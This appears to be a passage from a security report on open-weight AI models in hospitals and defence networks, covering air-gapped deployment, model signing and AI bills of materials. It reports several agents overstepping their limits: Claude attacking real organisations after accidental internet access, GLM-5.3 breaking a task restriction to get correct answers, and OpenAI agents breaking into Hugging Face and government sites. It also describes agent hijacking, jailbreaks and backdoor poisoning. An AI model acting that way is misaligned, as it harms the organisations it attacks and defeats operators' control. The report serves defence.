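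*Open-Source Software in Healthcare* (Weber, 2025) describes the same trade-off for open-source software in general. Hospitals gain control of their data but often rely on volunteers for support, which can overwhelm departments that are already short of staff. It also cites a study by the company Black Duck, which found high-risk vulnerabilities in 73% of the open codebases it examined in health care and life sciences. The finding is a reason to plan for patching, but it doesn't show that a closed product would be safer, since vendors use open-source components too.

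Local hosting is therefore a good choice for a hospital like Saint-Luc, which has engineers, a cybersecurity team and a data-protection officer who worked on the assistant before launch. A small practice with nobody to install updates may protect patients better by using a vendor with a proper contract, or by doing without the assistant. A regional health authority could run one installation for many clinics to spread the cost, provided it kept each clinic's data separate.

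Hospitals use these systems. At Saint-Luc, 532 people used the assistant at least once a week, and Chinese hospitals have announced dozens of DeepSeek deployments. There is much less evidence of harm. AISLE describes what attackers could have done to OpenEMR, and the American Hospital Association counted attempted attacks in its warning about the picture proxy, but neither names a hospital that lost patient records through an open-source AI component. Griot and colleagues report no breach, but they were studying how staff adopted the assistant and weren't looking for one.

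The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that no breach has occurred. A hospital that loses records may tell patients what data it lost without disclosing, or even knowing, which software library the intruder exploited. Identifying the library requires logs that go back to the start of the intrusion. OpenMRS's search module keeps its query logs for 90 days by default, so a clinic that discovers an intrusion four months after it began will have no record of the earliest queries unless someone changed that setting.

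## Open-source AI on defence and intelligence networks

Defence agencies that run open-weight models on their own machines do so for much the same reason as Saint-Luc, to keep sensitive records away from outside companies. But many defence and intelligence networks have no internet connection, which rules out some of the attacks in earlier sections and makes flaws slower to repair. Defence officials also care more than most hospital managers about which country a model comes from.

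### What is public about defence use

Very little information about open-source AI on defence and intelligence networks is public, and much of it is second-hand. One detailed official account of a US government body running open-weight models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is part of NIST, the US standards agency. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI staff downloaded the weights of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, from Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers. An agency can therefore use Chinese weights without sending prompts to China, but this doesn't show that any military unit does so.

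Defense One reports that the Pentagon is interested in AI it controls, but names no programme, model or network. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* quotes Alastair Paterson, who runs the security company Harmonic Security, recalling press reports that Pentagon staff used DeepSeek for days before anyone blocked it. His account is second-hand and probably concerns the public chatbot, not downloaded weights. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes tests of open-weight models' hacking skills, but these don't show which models the British armed forces run.

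Agencies don't disclose which models and versions run on classified networks, what data the models read or whether anything has gone wrong. They have a good reason, since an adversary could use a list of components to work out which flaws to look for. As a result, outsiders can't judge any particular deployment. They can only reason from how isolated networks work and from tests of models that an agency could download.

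### How a model gets into an isolated network

On an isolated (or "air-gapped") network, every file arrives because somebody carried or sent it in on purpose. Procedures differ between agencies, but a careful one would go roughly like this:

1. On a connected machine outside, staff download exact versions of the model, the inference server and every package they need. They compare each file's fingerprint with the one its publisher lists.
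2. They scan the files, reject formats that can run code on loading, and try out the whole application on a test machine that holds nothing sensitive.
3. A second person approves the transfer. Staff copy the files to a disk, or send them through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.
4. Inside, other staff calculate the fingerprints again, which reveals any change made on the way, and repeat the scan.
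5. They place the approved files on the network's private mirror.
6. They repeat all this for each update. They also bring in fresh copies of the vulnerability databases, because a scanner inside the network knows only the flaws in its latest copy.

Isolation stops attackers who need to reach a server from the internet, like those who broke into Langflow. It would also have limited the LiteLLM malware, which depended on outside addresses. The slow procedure helps too, because PyPI removed the bad LiteLLM releases in under three hours, long before most agencies would have finished step 2.

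Importing and checking updates also delays security fixes. Suppose an agency imports updates once a month and takes five days to check them. A fix released just before a transfer reaches users after five days, and one released just after it takes about 35, so the average wait is about 20 days. That delay would be reckless for systems on the internet, as the attacks on Langflow showed. It is tolerable on an isolated network when the attacker is an outsider, who would first have to get inside. It is much less tolerable against a dishonest employee or someone using a contractor's stolen account, because they can reach servers without logins as easily as anyone could if those servers were on the internet.

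Isolation can also fail without anybody noticing. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic's Claude model was meant to have no internet access during 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations. An error gave it access in a handful of cases, and it attacked real organisations as though they were part of the exercise. The first breaches happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it went looking. These were test environments without the separate cables and locked rooms of classified networks. Still, an agency should regularly try to connect to the outside from within its isolated networks and confirm that the attempt fails.

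### What can still go wrong inside

Even on a network with no internet connection, crafted pickle and HDF5 files can misuse the permissions of the program that loads them, and a backdoor still responds to its trigger if the attacker can get the trigger into something the model will read.

Prompt injection is easier in intelligence work than in hospitals, where most letters on file come from well-meaning clinics. Analysts read captured documents, intercepted messages and foreign news reports, some written by people who want to mislead them. CAISI calls prompt injection through such material "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, such as programs that search files or send messages.

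On an isolated network, a hijacked agent can't email secrets to the attacker, but it can alter a summary by omitting a report or changing a figure. If it has permission to write files, it can also copy a document from a restricted folder to one that more people can open, and someone with no right to the document may then take it away. As with the record assistant, the remedies are to limit the agent's access and to list its sources so that the analyst can check them.

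### Its own model or a vendor's

An agency that downloads an open-weight model has its own copy of the files, so it can train the model further on secret material, keep one version for years, and run it without an internet connection. No company can withdraw that copy or block the agency's requests to it, the way requests from Hugging Face's investigators were blocked.

A vendor's closed model normally runs on the vendor's machines, where the vendor watches for misuse and can repair a weakness for all its customers at once. The best closed models are also stronger than the best open-weight models. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Some vendors may agree to install a closed model inside the agency's own network. That keeps the data inside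 the network, but the agency still depends on the vendor for every new version and is bound by its terms.

An agency that hosts its own model takes on the same security work as a hospital, including adversarial testing, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. But doing without AI has risks too, because staff with no approved tool tend to use unapproved ones. ITPro reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, then the interim chief of CISA, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. A review found nothing classified among them, and CISA said he had permission. The episode supports giving staff an approved tool, but it doesn't favour open or closed models.

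The industry's view of open-weight models shifted in the summer of 2026. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a statement supporting them, which Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others signed. The signatories praised models that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". The Pentagon reportedly wants to run models on its own infrastructure. Inspecting a model reveals less than the statement suggests, because nobody can read weights the way they read code.

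In 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended closed models, arguing that developers could test them thoroughly before release. Defense One attributes the change largely to business. Microsoft and Amazon now earn money by renting out machines and selling tools to people who build on other companies' models, so they benefit from cheap models. This motive doesn't make the statement wrong, and both companies also have billions invested in OpenAI, which sells closed models.

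Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive replied in a statement that he doesn't want to ban open-weight models outright, but he supports mandatory safety testing for all models and measures to stop China from copying the strongest ones. Julie Merz, a researcher at the company, predicted that within a year criminals would hit every rural hospital and city council at once with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest too. The dispute is mostly about what strangers will do with the same models, so neither side's argument settles what an isolated defence network should run.

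### What the tests of Chinese models measured

Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an agency that wants the best open-weight model has to decide whether their origin rules them out. CAISI's first large evaluation of these models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the results are relevant to an agency that would do the same.

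To test for hijacking, the testers hid hostile instructions in simulated tasks. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

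The testers also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

Later evaluations covered less ground, and the results varied:

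| Model | Published | Hijacking | Refusal of harmful requests | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | 12 times more likely than leading US models (R1-0528) | Complied with 94% after a jailbreak, against 8% (R1-0528) | Four times as many party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
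| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No success with public attacks; some with tailored ones | Refused most malicious questions, but no exploit-building tasks | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not reported | Did not stop attempts at hacking tasks | Not reported |

The GLM-5.2 test is the most useful for a defence agency because its setting resembles office work. The model acted as an agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tested four hostile tasks, each delivered through an email, a calendar event or a document, for 12 cases in total. For each case, it chose from 31 publicly known attacks the one that had worked best on a separate practice set. None of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

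CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks tailored to each model. It had earlier concluded that hijacking tests need to adapt in this way, because a model that resists known attacks may still have other weaknesses. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test used only one hostile task and one route, so the ranking is rough.

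CAISI also ran the closed models with their vendors' extra filters switched on, and ran GLM-5.2 with none, to match what somebody hosting it would get. This is a fair comparison for a buyer, but an agency could add its own filters to GLM-5.2, and CAISI's result doesn't show how much they would help.

Refusal scores are of limited use to an agency. They measure how easily a criminal can get help from the model, and CAISI acknowledges that anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. An agency that runs the model for its own cleared staff mostly needs it to ignore instructions from strangers. The model's slant matters more for some work. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking far more censored in Chinese than in English, so an analyst who tests it in English and then uses it on Chinese sources could easily miss the censorship.

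GLM-5.3, released in August, shows a different weakness. When the security firm Irregular told it not to reproduce computer code from memory, it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, relays the sensible advice to test whether a model keeps to a task's restrictions before giving it wider access. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to this risk. Reuters counted at least 20 studies of deception or rule-breaking by agents powered by Chinese models, but no case of one escaping its operator's control, which OpenAI's agents have done.

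### Objections to the tests

The US government presented the DeepSeek results as part of a contest between American and foreign AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that American AI "dominates", and President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate "adversary" systems. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested.

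However, later reports make it hard to dismiss the tests as advocacy, because they include results that favour Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. But by May 2026 CAISI (2026) had reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it had fixed its set of tests in advance. It also published GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking.

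Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 need more caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's maker. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular similarly reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

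### Suspected backdoors

None of these evaluations reports a hidden backdoor, and none of the tests listed in the GLM-5.2 assessment searches for one. A hijacking test checks whether the model follows hostile instructions, so it does not test for a secret phrase that only the developer knows. The evaluations measured the weak safeguards and the slant, but a planted backdoor is only suspected.

The suspicion has some basis. Detection methods can't rule out a well-made backdoor, and a foreign intelligence service could have a motive to plant one and the means to put the trigger into documents that American analysts will collect. No test can conclusively clear an American model either, and outsiders may have poisoned the web text it learned from, but its developer is within reach of US courts and contracts. For a classified network, where one wrong summary could do serious harm, that seems a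 good enough reason to prefer another model even without evidence of tampering. It is a much weaker reason for a hospital or a small company.

### US restrictions and their critics

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in October 2025 supporters of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, then still a bill, used CAISI's evaluation to argue for it. Congress has since dealt with Chinese AI on defence systems in the annual defence authorisation law, which a later section covers. Banning DeepSeek's chatbot keeps staff from sending data to a Chinese company. Model weights on an isolated network send no data out, so a ban on them has to be justified by the other concerns: hijacking, slant and possible backdoors.

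In July 2026 the argument moved to trade. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a coordinated signal from two US officials. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of large-scale distillation, or training its model on the answers of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". American companies need a licence to export to organisations on the Entity List, so a listing would restrict what Moonshot can buy from the United States, but it wouldn't in itself delete or outlaw weights that people had already downloaded.

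Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models because they cost American companies less, run on the companies' own hardware and are good at security work. Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert both doubt that distillation explains how good the Chinese models are. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that the other open models with coding skills comparable to GLM's are Chinese too, so a ban would leave defenders with weaker tools unless closed vendors relaxed their filters. These are not strong objections to a narrower rule for classified systems, because an agency would only have to accept a somewhat weaker model, and it has the money to buy a closed one.

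China and its AI companies may reduce the supply anyway. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change, but nobody outside the company has verified these figures. An agency that relies on Chinese weights would keep the copies it has but might not get equally capable successors.

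### Warnings about agencies and their contractors

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, former officials began to warn that government systems could be next. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was blunter. MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says* reports that he told vendors to stay out of the government market if they say they can't quickly fix known flaws that are exposed to the internet.

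Around the start of August, Gregory Allen, formerly of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nobody knows how widespread hacking by autonomous AI is. He also wanted the military to use advanced models to protect its systems. Remler expected a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's restricted model Mythos by early 2027. On 10 August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* that former officials and security experts had named three possible ways into government networks: old systems, contractors, and agencies' own adoption of AI.

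The nearest measurement is a test of Kimi K3 on a simulated company network by CAISI (2026) and the UK institute. The model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone first gives it a way in. A real network should be harder to attack because the simulated one had no defenders and was built with a path for the attacker, but a contractor's old, unmonitored system may not be much harder.

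Part of the August warning soon came true. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The Census Bureau and the SEC publish much of their data, so the access wasn't necessarily a break-in. Because the agents belonged to a closed vendor and the sites were on the internet, the case supports the worry about public-facing government systems but isn't evidence about open-source components or isolated networks.

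In June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can't keep capable models away from attackers and should focus on securing their own systems. His example is a hacker in Addis Ababa with modest skills who used two closed American models to attack at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past those by rewording them. If closed models' safeguards stop so little, patching a contractor's server would protect it much more than banning open-weight models would.

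## Listing, tracing and signing what is deployed

Before operators can repair a server, they need to know what software is on it, including packages like LiteLLM that other software may have installed. Three records help with this. A bill of materials lists the components. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a file, from what and by which process. A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since its signer released it.

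A bill of materials may list a gateway program correctly even if the copy on the server is a fake. Provenance records help detect such fakes. Under SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, a provenance record identifies the build service, its instructions and settings, and the fingerprints of the packages that went into the build, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The project's build service never produced the bad LiteLLM releases, so an installer that required a record from that service would have rejected them. But if the attackers had slipped their code into the build itself, the malicious release would have had a genuine record.

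*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a signed file carries the same signature on every site that distributes it, so the operator can't use the signature to tell which site a copy came from. For a hospital this is mostly an advantage, because staff can still check the signature after the file has passed through a private mirror or been carried on a disk into an isolated network. Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a download site's own controls don't automatically protect a file once it leaves the site.

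### A bill of materials for the record assistant

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists packages, and one for AI (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two widely used formats. Suppose that the hospital has fine-tuned a smaller Qwen3 model on its own clinic letters. In CycloneDX, the main entries for the record assistant would look roughly like this:

| Part | Entry | Where CycloneDX records it |
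|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3, with its exact version and download source | A component of type "machine-learning-model", which "pedigree" links to the fine-tuned model as its ancestor |
| Fine-tune | The hospital's own model, version 1, and how staff trained it | A second "machine-learning-model" component with a "modelCard" |
| Datasets | The clinic letters, marked as patient data; Qwen3's pretraining data, marked as unknown | "datasets", inside the "modelCard" |
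| Libraries | vLLM, LiteLLM, Docling and every package they need | Components of type "library" or "application", each with a standard package identifier |
| Licences | Apache 2.0 for Qwen3; each package's own licence | "licenses" |
| File hashes | A fingerprint of every file | "hashes" |

If somebody finds a defect in a version of Qwen3, the hospital can use the base-model entry to find every model it derived from that version. The entry needs the version as well as the name, because many versions share the name. More than half of the Chinese hospitals' DeepSeek announcements gave no version.

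### What the official minimum lists require

CISA said in 2023 that bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The current detailed US and G7 lists came out in 2026 and are voluntary, though some laws go further, as a later section explains.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner agencies, appeared on 29 July and replaced a list from 2021. Of its 17 data fields, eight describe each component, such as its producer, version and dependencies, and nine describe the SBOM itself. Ten of the 17 are new, including the component's hash and licence and the signature of whoever wrote the SBOM. If something is missing, the writer should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

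CISA wants the list to include indirect dependencies, so that an operator can rule out being affected by a flaw in an unlisted package. That conclusion is only as reliable as the tool that made the list. The signature shows that nobody altered the list afterwards, but not that the list was complete. CISA's minimum doesn't include completeness checks, but it suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components.

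The US list adds no fields for AI, and it lets writers leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include weights. A supplier might therefore meet the US minimum with a list that omits the weights and training data.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) fills most of this gap with its own list, dated 12 May, of 50 elements in seven groups. Thirteen elements describe each model, including its producer, hash, licence, limitations and training methods. Ten describe each dataset, including its origin and sensitivity. Another covers the flow of data between the system's parts and outside services. For Saint-Luc's assistant, that entry would show that some searches go to an index on Microsoft's cloud.

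The working group considered including in the list how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out. The omission matters a lot for an assistant that can run searches or change files, because a hospital comparing two products with the same model would want to know which one can act without approval. The group also warns that a list won't improve security much unless the operator connects it to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

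### Signing a model, step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

1. The signing program calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
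2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of the files with their hashes.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer holds, and saves the signature in a separate file. The model's files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the operator's program calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It uses the signer's public key to check that the signature matches the manifest. If either check fails, it should refuse to load the model.

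The signer can use a long-lasting key or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and gets a certificate that soon expires, and a public log records the signature. This avoids the weakness in LiteLLM's publishing process, which was a permanent key that could be stolen.

Suppose that a developer has split the weights into three files, called shards, and signed the folder. Somebody with access to the hospital's storage then changes one number in the second shard. Real hashes are 64 characters long, so this example shows four invented characters of each:

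| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash at loading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 4a0c | 4a0c | Match |
| Shard 1 | 91fe | 91fe | Match |
| Shard 2 | d37b | 58e2 | Different |
| Shard 3 | 06c9 | 06c9 | Match |

The server refuses the model, even though the other three files are intact. If the intruder also writes 58e2 into the manifest, the hashes match but the signature fails, because it covers the old manifest. The intruder could sign the new manifest with another key, and that signature would be valid. So the operator has to tell the checking program whose signature to accept.

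Signing has to cover every file in a model release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only the weights and treat templates and settings as files that anyone may edit. A template is the text that arranges the doctor's question and the patient's documents into a prompt, so an intruder who changed it could insert an instruction into every prompt. The attack in the paper fails if the developer signs the entire release and the operator checks the signature at each use.

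### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Now suppose that nobody touches the hospital's storage, but an attacker has planted 250 documents in the developer's pretraining text, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiment. The developer doesn't notice, trains the model and signs it. All four hashes match, and the signature is valid and comes from the expected developer, so the server loads the model. The model then misbehaves whenever the attacker's trigger appears in a letter.

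The signature check has worked correctly, because the hospital has the model that the developer released. Finding the backdoor requires the methods in the earlier section on tampering, with all their limits. The signature helps if somebody later discovers the backdoor, because every operator can then compare hashes and find out within minutes whether it has the affected version.

Many operators also run a file that the developer never signed. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and other people quantize them, converting each to about 4 or 5 bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. OpenMRS's default MedGemma model has about 4 billion parameters in a 2.5-gigabyte file, or roughly 5 bits per parameter, so it is almost certainly a quantized copy. The hash of a quantized copy can't match the original's.

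Whoever converts a model can sign the result, but a dishonest person could plant a backdoor before signing. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) therefore proposes that outsiders should be able to repeat the conversion and check that they get exactly the same file. This method is established for ordinary software, and over 96% of the packages in the Debian operating system can be rebuilt identically.

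Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce two converted files for each of four models whose publisher had named the version of the conversion software and supplied the other inputs. With only the published information, they could reproduce one of the eight files, and none of the four 4-bit files. Most of the failures came from two missing details, the precision the publisher had chosen for each block of weights and a compiler setting that changes how processors round numbers. Once they supplied both, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor. Fixing the rounding made no measurable difference to quality in the one model they tested.

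Repeating the conversion would catch a dishonest converter, but it would also reproduce any backdoor already in the original weights. A hospital with the staff to do so can avoid the risk of a dishonest converter more simply by checking the signature on the developer's weights and converting them itself.

### The 2025 guidance on AI data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published guidance with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use (NSA, 2025). It recommends that operators use trusted sources and log where data came from, check hashes, sign every revision of a dataset, and process data on trusted infrastructure. Its other six recommendations are conventional data protection: access controls, encryption, certified storage, privacy techniques such as masking, secure deletion and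 regular risk assessments. An AI system's output should normally have the same classification as its input, so a summary of a secret document would usually be secret too.

The guidance is more specific about training data that developers gather from the web. Many public datasets are only lists of web addresses. When the owner of a site lets its domain expire, anyone can buy the domain and replace the content. An attacker could buy enough domains to poison some datasets for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. The remedy is to publish a hash of each item, so that anyone who downloads it later can discard it if it has changed. Wikipedia takes snapshots at known times, and by one estimate attackers who edit pages just before a snapshot could poison up to 6.5% of it. Hashes wouldn't help there because the bad text would already be in the original.

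NSA and its partners suggest asking model providers to certify that their training data contains no known compromised data, and advise caution about models without such assurances. This advice is reasonable but limited, because a provider can't certify that its data is free of poisoning nobody has found. The agencies concede that filtering at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor".

They recommend adding more clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples, but experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later showed that extra clean text gives little protection against a simple backdoor. They also associate gradual changes in a system's behaviour with data drift, meaning that its inputs have slowly changed, and sudden changes with an attack. This test would miss a backdoor that is waiting for its trigger, because the system's behaviour has not yet changed.

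The American Hospital Association reported that its cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, called the guidance a "must-read for health care leaders". Most hospitals don't train models from scratch, so they can't control much of what its section on web data covers. But the advice on hashes, signatures and logged sources applies directly to the letters a hospital uses for fine-tuning and the documents its assistant searches.

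### Release records for HDF5

The HDF Group's *Strengthening the HDF5 Ecosystem* (February 2026) announced that the group was introducing bills of materials in CycloneDX format for HDF5. A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. The list for an AI application has to include indirect dependencies such as HDF5, because a hospital that installs Keras may never have heard of the library. Other programs may contain their own copies of HDF5. To find every copy on its machines, the hospital needs complete lists for those programs as well as the HDF Group's list of what is inside HDF5.

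The group also audited its release files to see whether users can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its developers built. This is a good sign, because many projects never check. However, the group presented the findings in a recorded session and didn't list them in the written update, so a user who reads only the update can't tell which releases had a problem or what it was. The bills of materials can't show whether a file is genuine, because a forger could attach an accurate list to a file that the group never released. Users also need published hashes and signatures.

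### How many models come with records

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an OWASP tool that collects public information about a model and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.3, which overstates completeness because 20 points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that the tool can fill in for any model. Of the other 80 points, the average model earned about 37 before deductions for missing fields. The section on limitations, safety and training was the weakest, at 19.5% complete. Nearly every model had a description, but few descriptions had any real content.

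*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined a broader collection of 1.9 million models, including many that hardly anyone uses.

| What the researchers looked for | Models examined | Share with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets in the generated list | 97,940 | 39.4% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Licence in the generated list | 97,940 | 73.1% | Erfan and colleagues |
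| Training datasets named in the model's metadata | 1,922,385 | 7.1% | *Permissive-Washing* |
| Base model named in the model's metadata | 1,922,385 | 29.6% | *Permissive-Washing* |
| A separate licence file | 6,664 | 6.6% | *Permissive-Washing* |
| Settings used to build the conversion software | 198 converted models | 0% | Liu and Tsai |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. More popular models probably have better documentation, and a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. The zero is partly due to the file format, which has no field for the build settings. Of the 198 models' pages, 19 named the version of the conversion software, but 18 of those 19 use two publishers' standard templates.

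No one seems to have published a count of how many public models carry a signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with the OpenSSF format, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but operators still have to set up signature checks themselves. As a rough comparison from ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to source code, which developers have been able to sign for much longer than models.

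Records are incomplete for several reasons. Developers may have legal or commercial reasons to keep their training data private. Much of the other information is in free text, links and separate files, where a tool may not find it, so some of the gaps in Erfan and colleagues' lists may be information that was published but not collected. Each person who fine-tunes or converts a model can pass on only what the previous person recorded. Publishers also gain little from signing as long as most inference servers load unsigned models.

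Operators can check signatures on their own machines. An add-on for Kubernetes checks a model's signature before the inference server starts, but only for deployments that staff have marked for checking. A hospital also doesn't have to wait for developers to sign their models. It can test a model, sign the approved folder with its own key, and set its servers to load nothing else. This ensures that doctors use the version the hospital tested, although the signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

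## Finding and fixing flaws in shared components

A hospital whose servers load only files it has approved and signed knows exactly which version of each component it runs, but those versions still contain undiscovered flaws. People have to look for the flaws and repair the code, and then every operator has to install the repair. When thousands of organisations share a component, different people usually do these jobs, and very few of them work for the hospital.

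### How the HDF5 audit works

On 31 August 2026 Heber and Pourmal published a 219-page audit of HDF5, the scientific file format in which Keras stores model weights. They examined the format, the core library, the official tools, the extensions and how the project builds its releases. In Keras, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's dataset service, they examined only the point where each reads HDF5 files. They worked from specifications, source code, advisories and bug reports available by 27 August, and mostly did not reproduce the flaws. They chose instructive cases, so the number of findings doesn't measure how common such problems are.

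The audit gives HDF5 no overall grade. The HDF Group, in *HDF5 beyond the file*, a summary for users, calls the question "Is HDF5 secure?" too blunt to be useful. Heber and Pourmal rate scenarios instead. A scenario specifies who or what starts the trouble, which versions or deployments it concerns, what conditions it needs and what harm follows. Each scenario gets a level for impact and a level for exposure, meaning how easily and how often it arises under those conditions. The two levels determine the rating:

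| Impact | Exceptional exposure | Constrained exposure | Broad exposure | Routine exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or systemic | High | High | Critical | Critical |
| Serious | Moderate | High | High | Critical |
| Material | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Limited | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

Two findings involving HDF5's external storage feature show how deployment affects a flaw's rating. Both have a "serious" impact. Hugging Face's service opened uploaded files automatically, so the exposure was routine and the rating is critical. In Keras, somebody has to load the malicious model first, so the exposure is broad and the rating is high.

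These ratings don't use CVSS scores because those normally apply to flaws in products, and Hugging Face's problem was in how its own service handled files. A hospital could use the same grid to rate its own document converter, which won't have a score in any public database.

The 14 findings fall into four groups:

| Rating | Number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | A service opens local files chosen by the person who uploads a dataset |
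| High | 4 | Malformed files corrupt memory in older HDF5 versions; Keras runs code despite safe mode; Keras reads local files; TensorFlow loads another user's plug-in |
| Moderate to high | 4 | The h5dump tool mishandles memory; labels stay readable in a file with protected numbers; a full disk damages a file; a crash damages a file |
| Moderate | 5 | Crafted files stop the reader; Keras requests too much memory; new HDF5 versions reject valid files; new versions reject faulty files that old ones accepted; an archive needs a plug-in that no longer exists |

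Seven of the fourteen ratings are firm. The others are provisional, including those for memory errors in the core library and its tools. Five of the firm ratings concern other organisations' software, for which there are precise advisories or, in Hugging Face's case, a detailed incident report. For the core library, nobody knows how many affected copies are still in use. The auditors are therefore most certain about products they didn't set out to audit, which is awkward, although they are open about the reason.

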